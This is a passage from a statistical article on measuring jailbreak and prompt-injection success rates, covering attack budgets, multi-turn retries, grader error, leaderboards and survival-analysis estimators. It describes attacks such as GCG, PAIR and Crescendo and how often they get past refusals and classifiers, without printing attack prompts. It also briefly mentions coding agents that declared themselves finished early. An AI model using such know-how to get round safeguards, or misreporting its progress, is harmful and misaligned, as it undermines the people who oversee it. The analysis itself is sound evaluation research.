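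An attack that uses eight fixed templates showed a third pattern. One template broke 62% of the objectives on the first call, a rate that random variation did not reach in its first ten calls. All eight together broke 95.5%, but a larger budget could not raise that figure because the attack had no templates left.

Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can require different amounts of computation. Random variation needs no attacker model, whereas some of the other attacks consult one many times before they send anything to the target. He and colleagues count target calls because an outsider can observe them, and because providers limit them and watch for abuse. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measure computation instead. One attack they study, GCG, uses the model's internal gradients to improve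 a string of text added to the request. One step of GCG takes as much computation as generating 92 further responses. An attacker who runs 250 steps and then draws one response for the final evaluation could have generated about 23,000 responses with the same computation. A budget has to be measured in the resource that limits the attacker, which differs between attackers.

### Retries in multi-turn attacks

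In a multi-turn attack, the tester can retry a single message, return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again with a new plan. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five such attacks on 159 HarmBench objectives under two budgets. The original budget followed each attack's published design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited budget allowed ten exchanges, at most three retries per message and no restarts.

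| Attack | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, limited | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |

On GPT-5, Chain of Attack went from 10 points ahead of Foot-in-the-Door to almost 20 behind. On GPT-4o, ActorBreaker, which can switch between different lines of approach, lost about half of its successes, while Crescendo, which follows a single plan of gradual escalation, lost none. The published designs had given some attacks a large advantage by letting them start again.

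Crescendo's rise from 74.2% to 79.3% on GPT-4o needs a different explanation, since stopping sooner can't by itself add successes. The two budgets used different retry rules and probably separate runs, and a gap of eight objectives in 159 could easily be chance. Other differences of about five points in the table deserve the same caution.

### What happens to model rankings

Most of these experiments were designed to rank attacks, but several also cover more than one model. In the MT-JailBench results, GPT-5 was harder to break than GPT-4o under all five attacks and both budgets. Switching from the original budget to the limited one widened the gap between the two models from 11 points to 35 under Chain of Attack, but narrowed it from 30 points to 16 under ActorBreaker.

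The choice of attack can matter more, and it can change which model looks safer. He and colleagues report that, with a cap of 100 calls, random variation broke 96.0% of objectives on Llama 3.1 8B and 54.5% on GPT-4o. Five fixed templates that disguise the request in a cipher broke 84.5% on Llama and 96.0% on GPT-4o.

Beyer and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the number of responses. They ran five attacks on 100 HarmBench objectives, saved the attack text from every step and sampled many responses to each text. They could then calculate success rates for different numbers of responses without rerunning the attacks. The comparison below covers two small open models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

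| Attack | Gemma, 1 response | Llama, 1 response | Gemma, 50 responses | Llama, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 61% | 71% | 96% | 96% |
| BEAST | 9% | 21% | 27% | 52% |
| PAIR | 18% | 12% | 44% | 36% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% | 37% | 84% | 68% |
| GCG | 25% | 32% | 73% | 65% |

Only GCG reversed the order of the two models. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's greater tendency to produce rare but severe responses, which would make its curve rise faster. With 100 objectives, however, gaps of seven and eight points could both be due to chance, so the reversal fits the theory of crossing curves but is weak evidence for it.

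The effect is clearer in two defended models: a version of Llama 3 protected by "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful content, and a version of Llama 2 trained to return to a refusal even after it has begun to comply. Under GCG, a single response succeeded on 3% of objectives for the first model and 6% for the second. With 50 responses, the rates rose to 12% and 37%. Testers who drew only one response would have judged the defences almost equally good and missed that, with 50 responses, the second was about three times as easy to break.

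### An agent benchmark scored at several caps

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) applied the same approach to AI agents. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that must not reveal another user's password. An attacker model makes up to 15 attempts, sees the replies and changes its approach. The defending model starts each attempt in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier ones. Three models played both roles, giving 945 runs, or 315 per defender. Each run ended at the first success, and the researchers then scored the saved runs at lower caps on attempts.

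| Cap | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 attempts, which they later revised to the figures above. Under either set of figures, a benchmark that stopped after one attempt would have found almost nothing.

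Attackers succeeded most often against Gemini at every cap. Opus and GPT-5.4 swapped ranks between the caps of 10 and 15 attempts, but the final difference of 25 successes versus 30 is well within chance. The models differed far more on particular scenarios. In a larger follow-up on the password scenario, attackers succeeded in 30 of 60 runs against Opus, 6 of 60 against GPT-5.4 and 3 of 60 against Gemini. In a scenario about forged reviews of a scientific paper, they succeeded in 26 of 60 runs against Gemini, one against GPT-5.4 and none against Opus. Adding scenarios of either kind would change the overall ranking more than adding five attempts did.

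The rise in success rate from one attempt to 15 came largely from learning. If every attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, about 5% of runs would have succeeded within 15 attempts, but 11.4% did. Among runs that had not yet succeeded, the success rate was about 1.7% per attempt on attempts 2 and 3 and about 0.5% on attempts 11 to 15. Jain and colleagues also tested the effect of learning directly on three scenarios, giving all attackers 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the model's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, compared with none of 36 for attackers without that history.

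In another experiment, the attacker succeeded in 57% of runs when each attempt opened a fresh session, but in 31% when the defender retained memory of earlier attempts. Two campaigns that both report "success within 15 attempts" may therefore describe different threats if one counts each new session as an attempt and the other counts each message within a session.

Testing every model on a saved set of attacks would remove this variation, but the result then depends on which attacks are saved. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences against all three models, three times each. Attackers had found 38 of the sequences against Gemini and 12 against each of the others. The replays succeeded 61% of the time on Gemini, 19% on GPT-5.4 and 11% on Opus. When the researchers excluded the sequences found against the model being tested, the rates were 40%, 7% and 3%. The models' order stayed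 the same, but including attacks selected for breaking a model had made that model look weaker.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of stopping at a success or of dropping broken objectives. Nguyen et al. and Zhang et al. changed the search along with the budget. He et al. and Jain et al. scored the same runs at different caps, but all of those runs stopped at the first success. The 945 agent runs still show how much the choice of rate matters when runs stop at the first success. The pooled success rate across their 13,189 attempts is 0.8%, while ASR@1 is 0.3% and ASR@15 is 11.4%.

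### False positives over many attempts

A larger budget also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. Let f be the probability that a grader marks a failed attempt as a success. On an objective that the attack never really breaks, the probability of at least one false success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^N

| False-positive rate f | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
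|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

If a grader wrongly marked 1% of failed attempts as successes, 63% of unbreakable objectives would appear broken within 100 attempts. Keeping that figure below 5% would require at most one error in about 1,950 failures. If errors are concentrated on a few objectives, the share that appears broken is lower than the formula gives for the average error rate f, because repeated errors on the same objective count only once.

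Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that this makes the success of attacks with many attempts more likely to be overstated. They recommend that researchers check flagged responses by hand, especially for these attacks.

A run that stops on a false success can miss a real one, and checking the log later won't recover it. Suppose each attempt at an objective has a 0.1% chance of really succeeding, and the grader catches every real success but has a false-positive rate of 1%. The true ASR@100 is 9.5%. The grader will stop the run within 100 attempts 67% of the time, and only one in eleven of those stops will be a real success. If testers then read the flagged responses and count the false ones as failures, their estimate falls to 6.1%. They can avoid this error by resuming each run after rejecting a flagged response.

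In the agent benchmark, 13 of the 945 runs ended early because of events that do not meet the main success criterion. The overall ASR is 11.4% if all 13 are counted as failures and 12.8% if all are assumed to have eventually succeeded.

Sampling past the first flagged response offers some protection against grader errors. In the study of sampling-aware attacks, the researchers read 400 responses that the grader had flagged as harmful. They judged only 59% of those from single-response tests to be real successes, and 54% of those from runs where only one of many responses was flagged. Most successful runs had several flagged responses, so at least one was likely to be real, whereas a run that stops at its first flagged response has only one.

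Gemma and Llama still swap ranks after the same audit's corrections. With one response, the corrected GCG rates are 20% for Gemma and 25% for Llama. With fifty, they are 70% and 62%. The single-response corrections imply that about 79% of flagged responses were real, which does not match the stated 59%. This discrepancy could change the single-response ranking only if the error rates differ between the two models, because multiplying both rates by the same number preserves their order.

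### Unchanged requests and three graders

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much graders' results can differ when an attacker repeats a request. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and drew 100 responses to each at a temperature of 0.8, a common default. The first of their three graders, a keyword grader, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is a Qwen3 model that follows written scoring instructions.

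| Grader | 1 response | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 model | 0% | 50% |
| Reading by hand | not reported | about 42% |

All three graders agreed on the single responses but disagreed widely after 100 attempts. Some responses that passed the keyword test were incoherent text containing words from the request. A small test on single responses can easily miss such false positives. A grader with a false-positive rate of 2% has a 36% chance of making no errors on 50 failed attempts, yet it would flag 87% of unbreakable objectives as broken within 100 attempts.

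Grader error does not explain the whole increase. One author's informal hand reading suggests that repetition alone got the model to comply with about 21 of the 50 requests, though it had refused all 50 the first time.

The choice of grader can also change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into less widely used languages ranked first under keyword matching, with a 96% success rate, but last under the Qwen3 grader, with 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor help.

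Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop in success rates for multi-turn attacks when they required three graders to agree. On GPT-4o, with the original budgets, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% under its own grader to 17.6%, while Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. Requiring agreement removes many false positives, but it also rejects any real success that one grader misses. If an attack's own lenient grader ended conversations too early, the stricter figure may also understate what the attack could have achieved. With limited budgets and all three graders, Crescendo had the highest success rate on GPT-4o, at 67.3%, after ranking fourth of five in the original comparison.

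### Graders that err differently on different models

When a grader's error rates differ between models, repeated attempts enlarge the bias described earlier. Suppose no attack actually succeeds against either of two models, but the grader's false-positive rate is 0.2% on one and 1% on the other. After one attempt, their measured success rates differ by less than a percentage point. After 100 attempts, the measured rates are 18% and 63%.

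Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used graders on about 5.3 million responses. The graders' disagreement varied by up to 24% between models, even among four derived from the same Mistral 7B, and by up to 25% between attacks. Changing the grader can therefore favour one model over another, although disagreement alone does not show which grader is wrong.

Human grading narrowed a published safety gap between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Guan and colleagues had tested on 313 harmful prompts. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart that the automated grader found safe responses on 87.5% of prompts for o1 and 78.9% for Claude, a statistically significant difference. When humans graded the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%. With 313 prompts per model, chance alone would produce a gap of two points or more about 38% of the time.

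In the three-grader comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the overall ranking of models survived. The table averages the eight attacks.

| Model | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |

The average doesn't show that Llama 2's ranking reversed between graders under PAIR, an attack in which one model refines requests to another. The trained classifier put PAIR's success rate at 60% on Llama 2, the highest of the three models, and 44% on Vicuna. The Qwen3 grader put it at 8% on Llama 2, the lowest of the three, and 34% on Vicuna. A study that used only PAIR could have ranked Llama 2 as either the easiest or the hardest of the three to break, depending on the grader.

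Jain and colleagues show how a model's style of response can produce such a reversal. Their main check looks for protected information in particular parts of the output, such as the agent's decision field, while a broader check searches the whole output, including refusals and quoted text. The main check found 25 successes against Opus and 30 against GPT-5.4, while the broader one found 48 and 34. Most of the extra cases came from two scenarios, and in some the model repeated text that the attacker had supplied. If the success criteria forbid any appearance of the text, the broader check is right, but if they are meant to catch only leaks of new information, it penalizes a model for quoting what it refuses to do.

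## What public campaigns and safety rankings report

In 2026, testing companies, developers and a government institute published attack results for models that were newer and better defended than most of those in the experiments above. These results are observational, because each publisher chose its own attacks, cap and grader, and nobody reran the campaigns with only one of these changed.

### FAR.AI's count of reusable attacks

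In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a ranking of how well leading models resist misuse. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), counts attacks, whereas ASR@N counts objectives. An attack qualifies as a "universal jailbreak" if the same template gets real help on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

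The team built 1,500 attacks from 67 known techniques. It generated 1,000 by combining techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer wrote the other 500. The team used the same 1,500 attacks on every model and did not adapt them to a model's replies. In each domain, an attack had to work on 4 of 8 requests, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost per random find |
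|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

This design avoids most of the distortions described so far. Dropping weak attacks early does little harm, because an attack that works on 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing either screen. The team also tested the whole pool instead of stopping at the first find. For the random attacks, Timm and colleagues' 95% intervals run from about 50 to 80 finds on Grok and from 11 to 28 on Gemini, so chance does not explain why Grok had more. The size of the gap depends on the attacks, since Grok had 3.5 times as many finds as Gemini among the random attacks but only 1.7 times as many among the expert ones.

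In the first screen, Fable 5 and Sol ran at a medium reasoning setting, while Grok and Gemini ran at high. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to break, so the lower setting put Fable 5 and Sol, the two models that withstood the attacks, at a disadvantage.

The zeros are more informative because the same attacks succeeded hundreds of times on other models, so the toolkit can find weaknesses where they exist. But with no universal jailbreaks found in 1,000 random attacks, their true share could still be as high as 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 of those could be universal. The team also left out attacks that search against a live model, which it describes as particularly effective against well-defended targets. In August, FAR.AI's head co-wrote AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How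 to Fix It*, which notes that universal jailbreaks exist even for the most advanced models. This is consistent with finding none in July, because the July method was narrower.

The grader makes the 75% bar stricter than it looks. When staff labelled 600 responses by hand, the grader had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates held for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The miss rate was similar on Gemini (24.7%) and an older Grok model (23.0%). It is unknown for the well-defended models, because the 200 responses sampled from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no real successes.

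The dollar figures are less reliable than the counts. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok in its weakest domain, cyber, at $24, which is the money spent divided by the number of finds. The technical report also models an attacker who stops at the first confirmed find. For that attacker, cyber costs $206, the most of the four domains in which Grok broke. The post also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but according to the report, $58 buys an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and the team found no universal attack for Grok in biology.

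Where the team found nothing, it reports a censored cost per find of more than $14,200. It gives the same figure for all twelve such combinations of model and domain, including Grok in biology. But the random search on Grok produced 63 finds at $58 each, so the entire search cost about $3,700. When a search finds nothing, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average cost per find is more than about a third of the money spent. For Grok in biology, that third is at most $1,200. Even a valid bound would apply only to the average cost. If the average were $14,200 and each dollar had the same chance of producing a find, 7% of attackers would succeed within their first $1,000.

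### Gray Swan's benchmark and contest rates

The security company Gray Swan publishes two kinds of break rate side by side. The benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* use ASR@1, the chance of a break within one attempt. The company tests each new release on the same private items, using attacks it collects through public competitions.

| Model (date of report) | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
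|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (17 November 2026) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (18 November 2026) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Many academic papers don't report the number of attempts next to the rate, though doing so is good practice. But even when they do, the first-attempt rate doesn't determine the success rate over many attempts. If attempts are independent, a first-attempt rate of 1.4% is compatible with any attack success rate within 100 attempts (ASR@100) from 1.4% to 76%. The low end applies if 1.4% of objectives always break and the rest never do, and the high end applies if every objective has a 1.4% chance of breaking on each attempt.

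The tracker's front page shows these rates without intervals or sample sizes, which readers need to judge whether the order of close models reflects a real difference. With 1,000 attempts per model, the rates of two equally strong models would differ by at least as much as Astra's and Sol's do on chemical misuse in about 14% of comparisons. With 10,000 attempts per model, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

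The other kind of rate comes from the contests themselves. Between 16 and 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to anonymised models and achieved 157,308 breaks. Gray Swan reports a pooled 2.8% "breaks per attempt", with individual models ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Each message counts as an attempt, so a contestant who always succeeded on the tenth message of a conversation would have a break rate of 10%.

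Only 1,179 contestants, about a quarter, achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. A model's rate therefore depends partly on how many messages it received from these contestants. Differences in who attacked each model and how would have to be extreme to explain a 38-fold gap between the hardest and easiest models, but much smaller differences could reverse the order of models with similar rates.

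Attempts were unevenly divided between models in an earlier contest to attack AI agents. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, which lists breaks, attempts and the pooled rate for each model, shows 84,657 attempts on Grok 2 and 35,885 on an anonymised model called Orion. Grok 2 had more breaks than o3-mini-high (3,497 against 3,039) but a lower rate (4.1% against 4.7%). Contestants earned nothing for breaking the same behaviour on the same model twice, which encouraged them to stop after their first success and so gave harder behaviours more weight in the pooled rates.

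### Composite scores and fixed prompts

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. This prevents a model from topping the ranking by refusing everything, but the index therefore does not measure resistance alone. If refusals counted double in a simple average, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3. A model that refused 90% and answered 88% would get the same score, although it complied with ten times as many harmful requests.

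Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block harmful requests or responses. It explains that a motivated attacker could do the same, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. The comparison is reasonable for judging which system would help such an attacker, but it can't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably, because only some of the models had outside protection.

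Classifiers can account for much of a result. When Timm and colleagues sent Fable 5 their requests with no attack added, Anthropic's service blocked every request before the model produced any text. FAR.AI's zero for Fable 5 therefore reflects the model together with its classifiers.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a simpler design, which the data company Scale AI used in a September test of six models. All six received the same 1,849 human-written, single-message prompts. The worst model, an open-weight one, produced a violation on 44% of prompts. All the closed frontier models stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. Nothing in this design depends on earlier results, so ordinary statistics apply, and the 44% has a margin of error of about 2 points if the prompts are a random sample of their kind. But the test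 does not measure how the models respond to an attacker who tries again after a refusal.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, proposed another fixed design in 2025, in which every system faces the same public attacks and the same graders. Its "resilience gap" is how much the rate of acceptable responses drops under attack. Publishing the starting rate is also important, because a fall from 99% to 89% gives the same gap as a fall from 60% to 50%.

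### Figures in system cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the card for Fable 5, released in June. The card covers tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks had a success rate of 0.41% on Fable 5 and 2.09% on Opus 4.8.

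The summary's headline figure of 0.41% could be a share of attempts or of scenarios broken within 200 attempts. A share of attempts seems more likely, because a single broken scenario would amount to 0.41% only if there were about 244 scenarios. If so, and if attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, attackers would break 56% of scenarios within 200 attempts on Fable 5 and 99% on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 could therefore look less than twice as safe as Opus 4.8 when measured by scenario, although it looks five times as safe when measured by attempt. If a few weak scenarios accounted for most of the successes, both scenario percentages would be much lower.

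Other published figures concern a single attack. After Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access, citing a possible jailbreak. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That is strong evidence of a repair, but the figure covers only one attack that the developer already knew about, and other attacks may succeed more often.

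The dispute also shows that a jailbreak count depends on the severity threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out less severe ones. Anthropic acknowledges that developers and governments have no agreed severity scale, and has published a draft for comment.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Using one set for both models keeps the mix of attacks constant. But OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes tests with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods alongside new automated attacks. Reused attacks can lower the measured refusal rate of the model they were found on, as in the agent benchmark's replays.

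### Hours without a break

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures resistance by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, but the testers had still broken every system they examined.

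Hours of skilled work are easier to relate to a real attacker than a percentage is, and they suit testers who change tactics as they go. But each figure may come from very few searches, and search times vary widely. Suppose the chance of a break is the same in every hour of a search. If two equally strong models were each searched once, the longer search would take at least 42 times as long as the shorter, the ratio of seven hours to ten minutes, in only about 5% of cases. It would take at least 1.4 times as long, the ratio of seven hours to five, in about 83% of cases. The institute's reported improvement from ten minutes to seven hours is therefore probably real, while a change from five hours to seven would be weak evidence of improvement.

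A report of "no break found in H hours" gives only a lower limit on the average time to a break. Under the same assumption, that limit is H/3 hours at 95% confidence. If testers find nothing in 100 hours, the average could still be as low as 33 hours, and a new attacker of the same skill could have up to a 26% chance of success within ten hours. A ten-hour search that finds no break also doesn't show that the model is stronger than one that broke after seven hours. If the second model takes seven hours to break on average, a ten-hour search would fail to break it about a quarter of the time.

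The assumption of a constant chance is often wrong. If a successful attack takes twenty hours to develop, a hundred people working separately for an hour each will never find it, though one person with a hundred hours might. A team can also run out of ideas, and then its last fifty hours add less evidence than its first fifty. Total hours are hard to interpret without the number of testers, their skill, how long each one worked and whether they shared what they learned. A result from the same testers on a model with known weaknesses would also help, as the breaks on Grok and Gemini do in interpreting FAR.AI's zeros.

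Testing time can also change between releases. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. If a developer halves the testing time and the testers find fewer breaks, the model may be no safer than the one before.

### Different results for the same model

The main sources differ in what they count, how much effort they describe and whether every model faced the same attacks.

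| Source | What the figure counts | Attempts or effort stated | Same attacks on every model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Attacks that work on 75% of a domain's requests | 1,500 attacks | Yes |
| Gray Swan, benchmarks | Breaks within one attempt | One attempt | Yes, a private set |
| Gray Swan, November contest | Breaks per message | 5.7 million messages in total | No, contestants wrote their own |
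| Artificial Analysis | Weighted mix of refusal and helpfulness | Five evaluations | Same evaluations, but classifiers only on proprietary models |
| Oathout and colleagues | Prompts that drew a violation | 1,849 single messages | Yes |
| OpenAI, cyber jailbreaks | Refusals | One set of jailbreaks | Yes, for Astra and Sol |
| UK AI Security Institute | Time to a universal jailbreak | Minutes or hours | No, testers look for new attacks |

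These differences alone could explain some apparent contradictions. GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test but failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks. Suppose every FAR.AI attack had worked on 41% of cyber requests. The chance of a given attack reaching 75% on the full set of 72 is less than one in a million, so FAR.AI would still have reported no universal jailbreaks. The two results are therefore compatible, though other differences may have contributed. OpenAI's set may include attacks that had already worked on Sol, and a response that isn't a refusal may not count as real help in FAR.AI's test.

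Three evaluations of Claude Opus 4.8 produced quite different results. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it either. The cloud company Ubicloud gave it a perfect 100 for resisting PAIR and GCG, two attack methods from 2023. But *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and reported that its strongest adaptive search succeeded on at least 11% of them.

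An adaptive search can succeed by finding a different attack for each request, while a universal jailbreak has to work unchanged on most requests. If each fixed attack worked on a random 5% of requests, none would be universal, but an attacker who tried 100 of them on every request would succeed on more than 99% of requests. The red-team study also found that fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working and that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes. FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks, and its results on those agree with the red-team study's.

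An average over attacks can also hide the most effective one. Ubicloud scored the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 93.5 for resisting the same two methods. In a separate test of that model, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found a single attack text reusable across many harmful requests. If one attack in fifteen always worked and the rest never did, the average resistance rate would be 93.3%, but an attacker who knew which one to use would succeed every time.

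## Estimating success curves from trials that ended early

A search that ends without a break is a censored observation. Many logs contain these for individual objectives because testers gave up on some objectives before reaching the cap. Medical researchers face the same problem when a patient leaves a trial alive, since they know the patient survived at least that long but not when the patient died. *Survival analysis*, the branch of statistics that handles such records, can be applied to a red-team log by treating the number of attempts as time and the first success as death.

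### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

Suppose testers plan up to ten attempts on each of ten objectives and stop at the first success. They succeed on three objectives, on attempts 1, 2 and 4, and abandon three others after attempt 5. Of the remaining four, they succeed on one on attempt 8 and fail all ten attempts on the other three.

The *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, published by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier in 1958, works through the log one attempt number at a time. Let nₜ be the number of objectives that received attempt t, and dₜ the number that broke on it. Then

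1 − ASR@N = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_N/n_N)

Only attempts on which something broke change the product.

| Attempt | Objectives tried | Breaks | Share that held | Estimated share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 52.5% |

The estimate of ASR@10 is 47.5%. Counting the three abandoned objectives as resisted gives 4 in 10, or 40%, which treats 15 attempts that nobody made as refusals. Deleting them gives 4 in 7, or 57%. Deletion raises the rate because testers abandon only unbroken objectives.

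Kaplan-Meier counts the five failed attempts on each abandoned objective, then assumes that these objectives would have broken as often as the four that testers continued. One of those four broke, so the method adds a quarter of the three abandoned objectives, or 0.75, to the four known breaks, for a total of 4.75 in ten. The estimate is rough because there are so few objectives. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for this estimator, gives a standard error of 19 percentage points, and two-thirds of the variance comes from the single break on attempt 8.

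*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies the estimator to attacks on AI agents, counting the strategies tried on each objective instead of single attempts. Censoring occurs only at the same maximum number of strategies for every objective, so the factors in the product cancel (9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 7/10) and Kaplan-Meier gives the same answer as a direct count. Kaplan-Meier helps only when testing on some objectives is cut off earlier than on others.

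### Abandoning the objectives that look hardest

Kaplan-Meier relies on the assumption that the abandoned objectives were no harder or easier than the ones testers continued. This is reasonable if the money ran out partway through a randomly ordered list, but wrong if testers dropped the objectives that looked hopeless.

Kaplan-Meier can greatly overestimate ASR when testers abandon hard objectives early. In the earlier examples, half of Model A's objectives have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, so its true ASR@10 is 54.7%. Suppose testers recognise the hard objectives and abandon each one after three failures. From attempt 4 onwards they test only easy objectives, nearly all of which break, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate of ASR@10 is 99.6%. Counting the abandoned objectives as resisted gives 51.4%, which is much closer because few of them would have broken in the remaining seven attempts.

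Testers can't tell how hard an unbroken objective is from its own verdicts, because after five attempts every unbroken objective has the same record of five failures. Stopping early can bias the estimated success curve when the decision depends on other information, such as the topic, the tone of a refusal, a response that nearly complied, or results on similar objectives. The coding agents in *AgentXploit* that declared themselves finished with budget left may have been reacting to such signs, but a log of only successes and failures would not show whether they were.

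The log puts bounds on ASR@10 even without an assumption about the abandoned objectives. In the ten-objective example, between four and seven objectives would have broken within ten attempts, so ASR@10 for this set lies between 40% and 70%. The width of the range is the share of objectives that testers abandoned. If the abandoned objectives were at least as hard as the others, Kaplan-Meier estimates the upper limit, and the range narrows to about 40% to 47.5%. If a second model broke on 35% of the same objectives in complete runs, it did better on this set regardless of what the abandoned runs would have shown. If it broke on 50%, the ranking would depend on the assumption about the abandoned objectives.

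### Using every attempt in a full run

Testers who continue after a success can estimate ASR@N more precisely. If an objective received n attempts and c of them succeeded, the *combinatorial estimator* is

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

Feng and colleagues trace this estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on testing models that write code. It gives the chance that N attempts, drawn at random from the n on record, include at least one success. With two successes in 20 attempts, for example, the chance that five drawn attempts all fail is C(18, 5)/C(20, 5) = 8,568/15,504, or 55.3%, so the estimate for five attempts is 44.7%. Testers then average the estimates over objectives.

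The estimator is unbiased if the attempts are independent and have the same p. All N attempts in any given group fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The ratio in the formula is the share of groups in which every attempt failed, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^N. Using every group makes the estimate much steadier. For an objective with p = 0.10, the direct count for ASR@10 is either 0 or 1 and has a standard deviation of 48 percentage points. With 100 recorded attempts, the combinatorial estimate has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

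The formula works only when n is at least N, since nobody can draw 1,000 attempts from 100. No other formula avoids this limit. The average of any estimate based on n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)^N has degree N. When N is larger than n, the two can't be equal for every p, so forecasting beyond the recorded attempts always requires a model of how p varies.

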